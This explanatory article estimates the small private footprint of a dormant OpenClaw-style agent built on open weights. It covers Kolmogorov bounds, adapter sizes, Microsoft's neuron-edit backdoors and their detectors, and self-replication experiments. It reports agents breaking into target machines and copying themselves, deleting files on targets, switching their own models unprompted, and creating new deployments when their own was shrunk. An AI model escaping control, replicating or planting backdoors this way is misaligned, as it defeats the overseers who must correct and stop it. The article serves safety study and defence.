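# The small stored footprint of a dormant AI agent built on public open weights

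## What is a dormant AI agent made of, and which parts are already public?

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model proposes actions and ordinary software carries them out. The US standards agency NIST (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus scaffolding software that gives the model tools. The model takes up nearly all of the storage. Its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training, range from gigabytes to about a terabyte, while the instructions and notes that distinguish one agent from another are mostly short texts.

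Many developers now publish their models' weights for anyone to download and run on their own hardware. An agent built on such an open-weight model need not store the model while inactive, because whoever restarts the agent can download the same files again. It has to keep only its prompts, memory files, passwords, keys, and any code of its own, which together may total kilobytes. Such a small footprint could affect the work of people who search disks for unwanted software or clean machines after an intrusion.

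### How a request passes through an agent

OpenClaw is a convenient example because both its makers and outside researchers have described its files in detail. It is an open-source personal assistant that people install on their own machines and reach through messaging apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp. The *Agent loop* page of its documentation lists the steps of one run in order: intake, context assembly, model inference, tool execution, streaming of the reply and persistence (writing the results to disk).

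Suppose the secretary of an amateur choir runs OpenClaw and an open-weight model on a desktop computer to keep a list of who is coming to rehearsal. On Tuesday, a tenor writes on Telegram that he will miss Thursday's rehearsal.

His message first reaches the scaffold, the ordinary software that calls the model in a loop and gives it tools, files and network access. The centre of OpenClaw's scaffold is the gateway, which *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) describes as an always-on process that routes incoming messages to the right agent and runs its tools.

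Writers on agents use the word "scaffold" in different ways. *SIA* (2026) uses it as a synonym of "harness", meaning every fixed part of an agent, including the system prompt, except the weights. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats harness and scaffold as separate components. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a page by Northeastern University's Bau Lab, uses "scaffold" for the agent's text files. Separating code from text helps when listing what is public, because every OpenClaw user can have the same code but only the choir has its instructions.

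Next the gateway assembles the text for the model. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* lists the ingredients, stored as plain text in one folder: operating instructions, a persona, notes on the user, a curated long-term memory and a log for each day. Memory files are the text or database files in which an agent records goals, history and notes for later sessions. One of the choir's memory files records that there are only three tenors, and its instructions state that the list closes on Wednesday at noon. The scaffold adds the recent conversation, descriptions of the available tools and the tenor's message. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* points out that the model cannot access anything left out of this text, including the agent's own history.

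Inference software then loads the weights and computes a response to the text. *Phronix* (2026) describes a model as stateless, meaning that it keeps nothing between calls beyond what the caller puts back into the prompt. This is why the footprint is small. After a year of rehearsals, the choir's copy of the weights would still be identical to the one the developer published, and everything about the tenors would be in the memory files.

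The weights need not be on the same machine as the scaffold, which can send the assembled text to an inference endpoint, a network address where a running model answers requests. The scaffold also doesn't depend on one model. The agents that the Bau Lab introduces all use the same OpenClaw software, but some run on Claude, a closed model from Anthropic, and others run on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model.

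The model's output is either a text reply or a structured request to use a tool, which is a function that edits a file, runs a program or contacts a service. The scaffold carries out the request and returns the result to the model as its next input. In the choir's case, the model first requests a change to the attendance file and then an update to the online calendar. The calendar service accepts the update because the scaffold presents an access token that the secretary entered months ago. Such tokens, along with passwords, API keys and cryptographic keys, are the agent's credentials. They give it access to machines, services or money, and without them it can do little outside its own folder. After the calendar update, the model writes a one-line confirmation, the scaffold sends it to the tenor, and a record of the exchange is saved to disk.

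### What remains on disk after shutdown

When the choir breaks for the summer in June, the secretary stops the gateway and the inference software. This clears the conversation from working memory but leaves the files on disk. Some of the security tests in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) depend on a gateway restart having the same effect, and on the next session reloading the notes from disk.

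Gruber and Hilgert catalogued those files. They installed a February 2026 version of OpenClaw on a virtual machine, saved an image of the disk after each action and compared successive images to isolate what the action had changed. The vast majority of the agent's data lay in one hidden directory in the user's home folder. It held:

- the configuration, with earlier versions of it as backups
- login data for messaging channels and model providers
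- the instruction and memory files
- transcripts of conversations and tool calls
- definitions of scheduled tasks
- images and voice notes that users had sent

The configuration also names the model and its provider, so the disk holds a pointer to the weights even if they are stored elsewhere.

An examiner can find the parts that went into a prompt but not the finished prompt, because OpenClaw does not store the exact text it assembled for each model call. The storage layout also changes quickly. Gruber and Hilgert found transcripts and provider logins in separate text files, but the project's later documentation describes both as stored in a database for each agent.

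The choir's disk also still holds the weights, which take up far more room than the agent's own files. In July the secretary needs the space, so she deletes the weights, the inference software and OpenClaw's program code. The agent cannot run without them, but she can download them all again in September. OpenClaw's instructions for moving an agent to a new computer make a similar distinction. The user transfers the workspace folder and adjusts the configuration, and copying the old sessions is optional.

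### Public parts and private parts

The deletion is harmless only because the developer has published the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters are publicly available for download. For rebuilding an agent, the stricter definition in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) is more useful because it also requires the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the units a model processes), a full account of the architecture and enough code to run the model. Without these, the weights would be just a long list of numbers. Most open-weight models are not fully open source, since their developers withhold the training code and data, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains, but neither is needed to run the model.

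A closed model runs on the company's cloud, and its users send requests and receive answers. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* contrasts this with open-weight models, which run on the user's own hardware, where the developer has much less insight into their use. To run a closed model on hardware that its developer does not control, someone must first steal the weights and then keep the stolen copy, because no public source can replace it.

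Open release is also one-directional, according to Tse and colleagues, because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists the developer's inability to rescind access or monitor use among the distinctive properties of downloadable weights.

Sorted by where a person could obtain them again, the parts fall out as follows.

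| Part | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Base weights, tokenizer, inference software | Retrained weights or adapters that nobody has published |
| Scaffold | Released open-source code | Local changes to the code; configuration |
| Prompts | Templates that come with the scaffold | Instructions and persona written for this agent |
| Memory files | None | Notes, daily logs, transcripts |
| Tools | Built-in tools; add-ons from public marketplaces | Home-made scripts and add-ons |
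| Credentials | None | Tokens, passwords, keys |

Some parts are hard to classify as private or public. The Bau Lab's agents needed email, so they installed and configured Hydroxide, a program that connects to Proton Mail, and wrote down the procedure for use after a reboot. The procedure is private, but because Hydroxide is public, a line of text naming the package can be stored instead of the package itself.

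Altered models can be public too. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated", which refers to models retrained to stop refusing requests. An agent that uses one of them doesn't have to store its own copy. If the agent also uses an unpublished adapter, a small file of trained changes that the inference software applies on top of a base model's weights, it has to keep that file.

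Credentials are private, but whether a lost one can be replaced depends on who is rebuilding the agent. The secretary, unlike a stranger, can ask the calendar service for a new token.

### Dormant, idle and backdoored agents

An AI agent is dormant when its files are still stored but its scaffold has stopped and no model is running on its behalf. The scaffold must be stopped because a live one can call a model at any moment. The choir's agent is dormant from June to September.

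An idle agent's scaffold is still running. OpenClaw marks a session as idle when it is awaiting input, but the gateway keeps listening for messages. The Bau Lab describes "heartbeats", automatic prompts about every 30 minutes that let an agent check mail or calendars when nobody has written to it. Between heartbeats there may be no model computing anything for the agent, but its process still appears among the machine's running programs, and its connections can appear in network traffic. A dormant agent produces neither signal, so a defender has to search for it in stored files.

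Scheduled tasks are also inactive while the gateway is off. An entry for closing the attendance list every Wednesday is then a line of text that no program is reading. The agent wakes when a person or something else, such as the computer's startup routine, starts the scaffold and connects it to a model. The stored notes and prompts cannot do this by themselves.

People also use "dormant" for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour trained into a model's weights that appears only when triggered. *Stateful Agent Backdoors* (2026) examines backdoors whose effects extend over several sessions of an agent. A backdoored model may be running openly while only that behaviour is inactive. A search through the agent's prompts and notes could miss the backdoor because the evidence is in the weights. A dormant agent with clean stored files can also acquire a backdoor when it wakes, if the published weights it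 downloads contain one.

### The unique footprint

An agent's unique footprint is the data that someone would need to rebuild that particular agent and could not fetch again from public sources. It includes pointers, such as the model's name and version, because the person rebuilding the agent has to know which public files to fetch.

Anyone can install a fresh OpenClaw assistant from public parts, but it will contain nothing about the choir. Restoring the choir's particular agent also takes private data, and how much is partly a matter of judgement. If the agent came back with its instructions and curated memory but without its transcripts, the singers would probably see no difference in September, though an auditor who wanted to know why it cancelled a rehearsal in March would immediately notice that the transcripts were missing.

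Public weights are claimed to shrink an agent's irreplaceable part from gigabytes to kilobytes. This claim compares two agents that can run without a model company's consent: one that depends on stolen closed weights and must keep all of them, and one that depends on open weights and keeps only its own text, code and keys. An agent that reaches a closed model through the company's endpoint also stores very little, because the company holds the weights, but it can run only as long as the company accepts its requests. Compared with that agent, the advantage of an open-weight agent is independence from any single provider. It still needs hardware. Tse and colleagues observe that serving the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which someone has to supply.

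Someone searching disks could find the weight files easier to spot because they are so large, while the agent's few pages of text resemble the notes and settings on any computer. Deleting the model from a machine would remove a part that anyone can download again. The irreplaceable text might survive on the same disk or in a copy elsewhere, since OpenClaw's documentation recommends that users back up the workspace to a private online repository.

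It is still unclear how serious this is. OpenClaw's file layout and the survival of its notes across a restart have been demonstrated. The claim that an agent outside its owner's control would persist in the same form is an inference from those facts. The return of such an agent after months of dormancy is hypothetical, and nobody appears to have publicly documented a case. Tse and colleagues left loss of control out of the risks their framework identifies because, they say, no substantial evidence shows that open-weight release makes it worse than proprietary release does. They intend to add it if such evidence appears.

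## How many bytes does the agent have to keep for itself?

The files that make one OpenClaw agent unique take up about 50 KB, according to an estimate from early 2026. That is about 8,000 words of plain English, at roughly one byte per character. For agents with more to remember, the same estimate compares 1 MB of text with the weights of a 500-billion-parameter model, which take up 1 TB at two bytes per parameter, a million times as much.

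The 50 KB covers the text files with an agent's instructions and persona. It omits OpenClaw's own code, which anyone can download. It also omits the agent's history, to-do list, credentials, local code changes and any retrained weights, none of which is public. The figure therefore fits a young agent that runs a standard model. An older or more heavily modified agent may need much more.

### What OpenClaw stores and how it grows

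OpenClaw keeps the agent's instructions, persona and notes in the workspace folder, along with an optional skills folder for add-ons that only this agent uses. It keeps the configuration, logins, transcripts and search index in a separate state directory.

Most of the text files are short in a new workspace. The notes on the user, for example, have a budget of 4,000 characters per session. A dozen files of that length would come to 48 KB, so the estimate is plausible for an agent that has just started work. But the files can get much longer, since OpenClaw's editor accepts up to 2 MiB of text in each one, which is more than 40 times the whole estimate.

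OpenClaw advises users to leave the state directory out of the workspace backup. Someone who restores only the backup gets the agent's character and notes, but has to reconnect it to every account.

Suppose the choir's agent starts with 50 KB of text and adds 2 KB to its logs every day. It also handles 20 exchanges a day, each of which leaves 10 KB of transcript, including the tool calls. These rates are invented but modest. The workspace alone would reach 1 MB in the sixteenth month. With transcripts included, the total would pass 1 MB on the fifth day and reach about 74 MB by the end of the first year. A single photograph of the seating plan, sent from a phone, could take it past 1 MB immediately, since OpenClaw also saves the images that users send.

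Transcripts grow fastest because OpenClaw keeps nearly all of them. OpenClaw's *Session state on disk* describes them as append-only, meaning OpenClaw adds new entries at the end and leaves the old ones in place. When a conversation becomes too long for the model, OpenClaw adds a summary of it to the transcript.

OpenClaw's *Store maintenance and retention* gives each agent a generous default disk budget of 10 GB for its sessions. When an agent exceeds it, automatic cleanup tries to bring usage back to 80% of the budget. The choir's agent would take about 137 years to fill the budget, while an agent that worked through documents all day and wrote 50 MB of transcript a day would take 200 days.

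OpenClaw also has a 30-day age limit and a cap of 5,000 sessions, but for ordinary conversations it mostly archives old sessions with their text. Resetting a conversation also keeps the earlier transcript, but records of isolated scheduled tasks are deleted after 24 hours by default. An examiner may therefore find gigabytes of history on the disk of an agent that somebody could rebuild from a few pages.

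The search index also takes up space, but it adds nothing to the unique footprint because OpenClaw can rebuild it from the memory files at any time. According to OpenClaw's *Builtin memory engine*, the software cuts these files into chunks of 400 tokens (a token is a piece of text, about four characters on average), and neighbouring chunks overlap by 80 tokens, so each chunk covers about 1.3 KB of new text. For searches by meaning, an embedding model converts each chunk into a list of numbers. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, the default in mid-2026, produces 1,536 numbers per chunk, or 6 KB at four bytes each. The index can therefore be about five times as large as the memory files.

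The table below combines OpenClaw's documented limits with the rates invented for the choir. The sizes for code changes and credentials are rough typical values, and those for the adapter and the weights are calculated from parameter counts.

| Part | Approximate size | Growth with use | Part of the unique footprint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and persona | 10–50 KB | Slow | Yes |
| Memory files | A few KB at first; about 730 KB after a year | Steady | Yes |
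| Session history | About 73 MB after a year; default budget of 10 GB | Fast | Only if the rebuilt agent needs its full past |
| Search index | About five times the text it covers | In step with the memory files | No |
| Local code changes | 1–100 KB | Only when someone edits the code | Yes |
| Credentials | Tens of bytes to a few KB each | With each new account | Yes, unless the services will issue new ones |
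| Adapter | 34 MB in a typical case | None, unless someone retrains it | Yes, unless it is public |
| Full weights | 16 GB for 8 billion parameters; 1 TB for 500 billion | None, unless someone retrains them | Only if they are not public |

The instructions, the credentials and the first months of notes take up only kilobytes. An agent that must restore its complete history needs megabytes within a week, and a privately retrained model can add megabytes or gigabytes on the first day.

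### The shortest description of an agent

Adding up private files gives only a rough measure, since files may repeat one another or contain material that software can regenerate. Information theory has a stricter one. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. In the conditional version, the program may also read some other data at no cost. Let *a* be the agent's complete set of files, including the model it runs on, and let *D* be everything that is publicly available. Then

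K(a | D) = min { |p| : U(p, D) = a }

where U is a fixed general-purpose computer, p is a program for it, and |p| is the program's length in bits. This conditional description length is the formal counterpart of the unique footprint.

Nobody can calculate K exactly for arbitrary files, because no general method can prove that a shorter program does not exist. Any working recipe for rebuilding the agent does, however, give an upper bound. An obvious recipe is to compress the private files and add a pointer to each public file:

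K(a | D) ≤ (compressed private files) + (pointers) + c

The constant c covers the instructions for unpacking and combining the files, and it doesn't grow with the agent's notes. Common compression programs shrink English prose by more than half, so 50 KB of instructions might compress to about 20 KB. Transcripts often shrink further because they repeat the same formatting and phrases. Random keys hardly shrink at all because they contain no patterns.

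The pointers can be very short. A hash function such as SHA-256 converts a file of any length into a 32-byte value, and nobody has yet found two different files with the same SHA-256 value, so 32 bytes are enough to identify an exact weights file. In practice, the agent finds the model by the name and version in its configuration, which also take a few dozen bytes, and uses the hash to check that it downloaded the right file. A model split into 50 files needs 50 hashes, or 1.6 KB.

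The weights of a 119 GB open-weight model are about 2.4 million times as large as a 50 KB footprint. Over a home connection that uploads 10 megabits per second, the footprint would take 0.04 seconds to upload and the weights more than 26 hours.

The formula also shows that an agent's footprint can change while its own files stay the same. For example, if somebody publishes the owner's private 34 MB adapter, that part of the footprint shrinks to a 32-byte pointer. If the last public copy of the base model disappears, the footprint grows by the size of the model.

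K(a | D) also measures the shortest description that reproduces the agent exactly, including every character of its transcripts. An owner who can do without the transcripts, like the choir's secretary, needs only the shortest description of any acceptable version, and a page of summary can replace 73 MB of conversation. The 50 KB estimate is therefore reasonable for restoring an agent's character but much too low for restoring its records.

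### Fine-tuning and adapters

Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, is the main exception to the kilobyte claim. An owner who fine-tunes all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model and publishes none of them has a private file of 16 GB.

Most people who fine-tune open-weight models avoid this with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A model's weights consist mainly of large matrices (rectangular grids of numbers). LoRA leaves each original matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner ones, as Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, set out:

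W' = W + AB

If W has d_out rows and d_in columns, A has d_out rows and r columns, and B has r rows and d_in columns. Whoever trains the adapter chooses r, the rank. Only A and B need to be stored, and together they contain r(d_in + d_out) numbers.

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter has 16 × 8,192 = 131,072 numbers, while the matrix itself has 16.8 million. Across 128 such matrices, the adapter has 16,777,216 numbers, as many as a single original matrix. At two bytes each, they take up about 34 MB.

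That is roughly 670 times the 50 KB estimate, but still about 3,500 times smaller than a 119 GB model. The size depends on the adapter's rank and the model's shape. The amount of training doesn't affect it, so an adapter trained on ten examples is as large as one trained on a million.

Lowering the rank shrinks the adapter, but even at rank 1 the one in the example takes 2.1 MB. Morris and colleagues give a minimum of about 3 million parameters for a rank-1 adapter on Meta's Llama3-8B, which would be 6 MB at two bytes each. A dormant agent with a conventional private adapter therefore takes up megabytes, even if its notes fit on a page. An agent that its owner has customised through text alone, like the choir's, has no adapter to store.

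### How small can a change to the weights be?

Morris and colleagues asked whether useful training needs even that many parameters. Their method, TinyLoRA, first finds the most important directions of each matrix in the model. Anyone with the public weights can repeat this calculation, so the agent doesn't need to store the result. TinyLoRA then mixes those directions using a set of fixed random matrices, and training adjusts only a short list of numbers that set how much each random matrix contributes. Many parts of the model can share the same list.

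The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 7.6 billion parameters, on math word problems from the GSM8K dataset. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each problem several times and receives a reward for correct answers. With 13 trained numbers, which take up 26 bytes, the model solved 91% of the test problems.

It is less clear how much of that the 13 numbers contributed. Morris and colleagues give the untrained model's score as 76% in their text but 88.2% in their table of results. The gain is about 15 percentage points by the first figure and less than four by the second. Averages over six mathematics tests are more informative. Training the 13 numbers raised the average score from 40.3 to 50.1, while retraining all 7.6 billion parameters raised it to 55.2. The 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, therefore produced about two thirds of the improvement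 from full retraining.

Someone rebuilding the model would need slightly more than the 26 bytes. The random matrices must be identical to the originals, so the package also has to identify the program that generated them and its starting value. If that program is public, a short pointer to it is enough.

Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written answers, needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to perform as well, so the result doesn't show that all fine-tuning can shrink to a few bytes. Morris and colleagues suggest that a right-or-wrong reward supplies at most one bit of useful information per attempt, whereas a written answer contains many details that the model is trained to reproduce, relevant or not. They also note that the original training data for Qwen models may have included similar problems.

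This suggests that the tiny update brought out an ability that the model largely had already. But 26 bytes could not hold private knowledge such as the choir's membership list. An agent might be able to store a changed habit in very few bytes, but its facts still need space in proportion to their number. The evidence for tiny updates so far comes from mathematics, and it isn't yet known whether they can change how an agent plans or uses tools.

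### Microsoft's neuron edits

Another kind of small change is to edit individual neurons, the small computing units in a model's layers. In November 2026, Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) announced that editing fewer than ten neurons could plant a backdoor in an agent's model. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, altered neurons that normally contribute almost nothing, so that a chosen trigger made the model issue a preset command. They demonstrated this on three open-weight models. In the smallest, with 8 billion parameters, they edited seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer.

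Each of the seven edited neurons has three lists of weights, each as long as the model is wide. Assuming a width of 4,096, which is common for models of this size, the seven neurons have 86,016 weights and take up about 172 KB. This is tiny beside the model's 16 GB, but more than three times the 50 KB estimate for an agent's entire text. The edit produces only one short command. It adds no goals, memories or contacts, so an agent with an edited model would still need its text files.

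Zeng and colleagues have demonstrated the edits in experiments. Microsoft has not seen attackers use them, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). The idea that a dormant agent would store such an edit is hypothetical.

The detection tests are more directly useful to defenders. Zeng and colleagues assembled 114 edited variants of three base models and 103 unedited public models. They asked two AI systems, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to inspect each model separately. Each system had two hours per model and could examine the weights and run the model, but had no clean copy for comparison.

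Astra flagged 73% of the edited models and gave no verdict on the rest. It also gave no verdict on 99% of the clean models, so it was almost useless for declaring a model safe. Opus 5.5 cleared 96 of the 103 clean models and flagged only two, but it also cleared 47 of the edited ones.

Zeng and colleagues then built a conventional detector that combines five features of a model into a probability that someone has edited it. Two of the features measure whether a neuron's weights are unusually large or small compared with others in the same layer, and came from studying how the AI auditors had found the edits. The other three came from the researchers' knowledge of how their own method constructs an edited neuron. They fitted the detector on 151 models and tested it on the remaining 66, where it caught 32 of 35 edited models (91.4%) and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%).

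These figures probably overstate the detector's performance. The test included only 31 clean models, so three false alarms are compatible with a true false-alarm rate anywhere from about 2% to 26%. The detector also had inside knowledge. When it used only the two features derived from the AI auditors, it caught the same share of edited models but flagged 32% of the clean ones. A defender facing an unfamiliar kind of edit might have only such general features.

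In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam objected that Microsoft's announcement gave no operational detection rates, false-positive rates or costs. The paper does report experimental rates. Kirkwood also objected that catching experimental edits does not show that a scanner would catch an attacker who designs around it, and that objection still stands. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the detector only on the kind of edits they had studied.

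Comparing the model with its original weights is more reliable. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, told Help Net Security that dependable detection requires this comparison. It can reveal the backdoor because ordinary fine-tuning changes weights across the whole model, whereas this backdoor makes large changes to a few lists of weights. With open weights, a defender can download the same base model that a dormant agent would rely on, but they still need to know which model that is and get a trustworthy copy. An examiner who finds only a small file of changes can inspect it directly, but must apply the changes to the right base model to test how the agent would behave.

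## Can a working agent be rebuilt from so small a package?

In laboratory tests, AI agents have copied their own files to a second machine, downloaded a public model, installed the software to run it and started a working replica. But the researchers had prepared the hardware beforehand, and the agents were already running when the copying began, whereas a dormant agent has to start from files alone.

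### What a rebuild needs

When the choir's secretary brings her agent back in September, she needs five things:

- the private files
- a model
- OpenClaw and the inference software
- hardware powerful enough for the model, or an inference endpoint, which also saves her the download and the inference software
- valid access to the accounts that the agent uses

She also has to start the scaffold. The private files alone are just a folder of documents she can read. A rebuild can also partly succeed. If the calendar token has expired, the agent would answer the tenors but leave the calendar unchanged.

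The private files act as a description of the agent. The mathematician John von Neumann argued that a self-reproducing machine needs a description of itself and must use it twice, first as instructions for building the offspring and then as something to copy into it. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) applies this idea to language models, which normally cannot read their own weights and so cannot copy themselves the way a program copies a file. In each generation, the experiments train a new tiny model, with about 10,000 to 1.2 million parameters, from a written description. In the simplest case, the offspring learn only to repeat this process, because a full copy would have to learn everything its parent knows.

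An agent built on a public model avoids that problem, because it can download the trained weights.

### Getting a model running on a new machine

The most direct evidence comes from *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley. The researchers tested whether an agent could set up a complete replica of itself on another machine. In the main experiments, each run used two containers, isolated compartments that behave like separate computers, on a server with graphics processors (GPUs). One container held the agent, its scaffold and a set of weights. The other was a weakly defended target that the agent first had to break into. The agent received a single prompt and no further human help.

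A run counted as a success only if the model on the target answered requests, so the agent had to find the model files, get the weights onto the target, install inference software and get it running. The largest model, Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5-122B, has about 119 GB of weights and ran on two Nvidia H100 data-centre GPUs. The smaller Qwen3.6-27B ran on one older A100. Agents based on Claude or GPT cannot copy their own weights, so the researchers had them install Qwen3.5-122B instead.

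| Model directing the agent | Runs without a refusal | Working replicas | Replicas among runs that reached the copying stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 9 (19%) | 9 of 15 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 16 (33%) | 16 of 27 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 6 (16%) | 6 of 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 29 (81%) | 29 of 35 |

The percentages leave out refusals. Qwen3.5-122B declined the task in 77 of its 124 runs, so its nine replicas are 7% of all its runs.

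These figures also combine breaking in with rebuilding, and someone restoring an agent to their own computer doesn't need to break in. The last column better shows how hard the rebuild itself is. Once copying was under way, both Qwen models produced a working replica about 60% of the time, and Opus 4.6 did so 83% of the time. The samples are small, and the runs that reached copying may have been the more promising ones.

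Most of Opus 4.5's failures came at the last step, getting the replica to answer. It transferred the weights in 32 of 37 runs and started the inference software in 26, but only six of those replicas answered. Opus 4.6, released three months later, got an answer from 29 of the 34 replicas it started. Opus 4.5 had all the files it needed in most of its failed runs, so the size of a package is a poor guide to how hard it is to get the agent working again.

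In most successful runs, the agent copied the weights from the first machine. In a smaller fraction, it worked out without prompting that the model was publicly available and downloaded it from Hugging Face. Air and colleagues saw this most often with Opus 4.6. The claim that a dormant agent can be stored in kilobytes depends on this step, because the public download replaces the 119 GB of weights. However, the agent in these runs had a complete copy of the weights within reach and could see which model to look for.

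An earlier study at Fudan University in Shanghai tested more models but didn't require the agent to break into the target machine. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) combined 32 models with the same scaffold and gave each resulting system ten attempts. They gave the agent the passkey to the target machine and told it to replicate itself there. Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once. The best two, based on Mistral-Large-Instruct-2411 and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, each succeeded in seven of ten attempts.

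Each agent had to transfer a project folder that contained the weights, scripts for starting the model, the scaffold's source code and a list of required software packages. Pan and colleagues had deliberately left some packages off the list, so the agent had to notice the gaps and install what was missing. In further trials with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the target machine lacked basic software or had too little disk space. The agent still replicated in some of these trials, and it sometimes deleted files on the target to make room. A stored package may therefore not need complete instructions if a capable model is available to fill in what is missing.

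### Replicas that carry no weights

An agent can be rebuilt without copying any weights to the new machine if it can call a model running elsewhere. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) ran agents based on 21 models on Kubernetes, software that keeps a chosen number of copies of a service running across a group of machines. Each replica of an open-weight agent needed a full copy of the weights and had four data-centre GPUs. A replica of a closed-model agent consisted only of the agent system and its configuration, because every copy called the same remote model. It needed no GPUs and ran with 32 GB of ordinary memory.

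Each model had ten trials in each of two scenarios. In the first, the agent's workload rose and it could add replicas to handle it. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in all ten trials and never created more than the task required. In the second, an automated process kept shrinking the agent's own deployment, the group of replicas that Kubernetes manages together. The agent passed if it created a separate deployment with at least three replicas. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this in seven trials, Claude Sonnet 4 in four, and OpenAI's o4-mini in none.

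These results are weaker evidence that an agent can be rebuilt than the word "replication" suggests. The agents mostly requested more copies of a service that Kubernetes was already configured to create. They didn't have to gather private files or restore a memory. Some failed to identify their own deployment. For example, an agent based on the small model Qwen3-8B picked the first deployment in alphabetical order and scaled up an unrelated service.

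Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025), in *SOCK*, came closer to testing a small package. Their agents worked in containers with about 1 GB of disk space and a 10 MB limit on network traffic, far too little to move a large model's weights. The five tasks were to copy the agent's own code, start a new process, keep a process running in the background, schedule a relaunch and copy the code to a neighbouring container. Eight models passed 26 of the 40 combinations of model and task. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight GLM-4.5 passed all five tasks.

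Each model attempted each task only once, and the pass criteria were loose. In the scheduling task, a harmless script could stand in for the agent. In the last task, the copy had to arrive in the other container but did not have to run. An agent could therefore pass all five tasks without any of its copies contacting a model. Raizada and colleagues showed that current models can handle an agent's small files, but they did not show that those files become a working agent at their destination.

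A replica without weights also depends on whoever runs the model. Pan and colleagues mainly chose open-weight models for this reason. If OpenAI turned off the server behind one of its models, the original agent and all its replicas would stop together. Critics made a related objection to Anthropic's October 2026 experiments with small models on cheap devices. The controlling model ran elsewhere, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026).

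### Hardware and accounts

Someone also has to provide the hardware, and in these experiments the researchers always did. Air and colleagues put the rental price at $5–8 an hour for the two H100s and $1–2 for a single A100. A model with 14 billion parameters also replicated itself in tests by Pan and colleagues, who say a mid-range personal computer can run it. They give its success rate as 10% in one place and 30% in another.

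Whether an agent could rent the hardware for itself is a separate question. *RepliBench*, a set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute, divides autonomous replication into obtaining weights, obtaining resources, installing a copy on new hardware and keeping it running. The tests of obtaining weights involve taking them from a protected server. An agent built on a public model doesn't need to do that, but the other three abilities still matter.

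The institute tested seven models. In 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, the best model had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The models were good at using cloud providers' websites, choosing suitable machines and handling cryptocurrency. They failed the identity checks for ordinary financial services, and they struggled to set up an agent from scratch that would keep running reliably.

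These results come from early 2025 and are probably out of date. Air and colleagues cite a later UK AISI report in which measured replication ability rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. UK AISI also tested the abilities separately, often with simulated services, and cautions that success on every task would not guarantee that an agent could replicate from start to finish.

The choir's secretary would hardly notice most of these obstacles, because she owns a computer, has a bank account and can prove who she is. An agent acting without an owner would have to get past the obstacles itself or find someone to do it.

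### Does the rebuilt agent behave like the original?

In principle, the choir's agent should treat the tenors in September as it did in June. The model is stateless, so the same weights, text and settings give the same probabilities for every reply. The wording may differ, because inference software usually picks at random among likely continuations. The agent will also have lost anything it never wrote down. If the secretary has a smaller computer and downloads a compressed version of the model, the weights will differ slightly, and the agent's judgement may change a little.

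The replication experiments tested much less than this. Pan and colleagues define a replica as a copy with the same functionality as the original, but they counted a copy as successful if the model server and the agent program were both running and the agent answered a greeting. The project folder held code for managing memory but no stored notes for the replica to use. Zhang and colleagues counted replicas but did not compare their behaviour with the original's.

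Palisade's experiments give a little more information, because some of the replicas went on to attempt the same task against a new target. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of non-refusing runs in the first round, 9% in the second and 6% in the third. The targets changed between rounds, so the drop doesn't show that the copies were worse. Refusals varied even more, with the same weights refusing in 62% of runs in the first round, none in the second and 78% in the third. The wording of the prompts also varied, which may account for part of this. If an investigator rebuilds an agent and it refuses a harmful task once, that doesn't establish that the original would have refused too.

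The 81% for Opus 4.6 doesn't measure how closely the replica resembled the original agent. Opus installed the replica, but the replica ran on a different model, Qwen, with the scaffold and configuration that the researchers supplied.

A stored agent may have to be rebuilt on a different model, for instance if the old one is no longer available or the new computer cannot run it. Collins (2026) reported in *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* that running agents tested by the security lab Irregular had replaced their own underlying model without being told to. Changing the model's name in a configuration file is easy, but the new model may interpret the same instructions differently.

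Researchers tested how well a chatbot persona survives such a move. They took a prompt from Reddit that tells the model it has "awakened" and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o until it favoured this persona. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then asked the persona what a successor should preserve and used the answers to help create 50 training conversations. The researchers trained fresh copies of GPT-4o and Meta's open-weight Llama-3.3-70B on these conversations.

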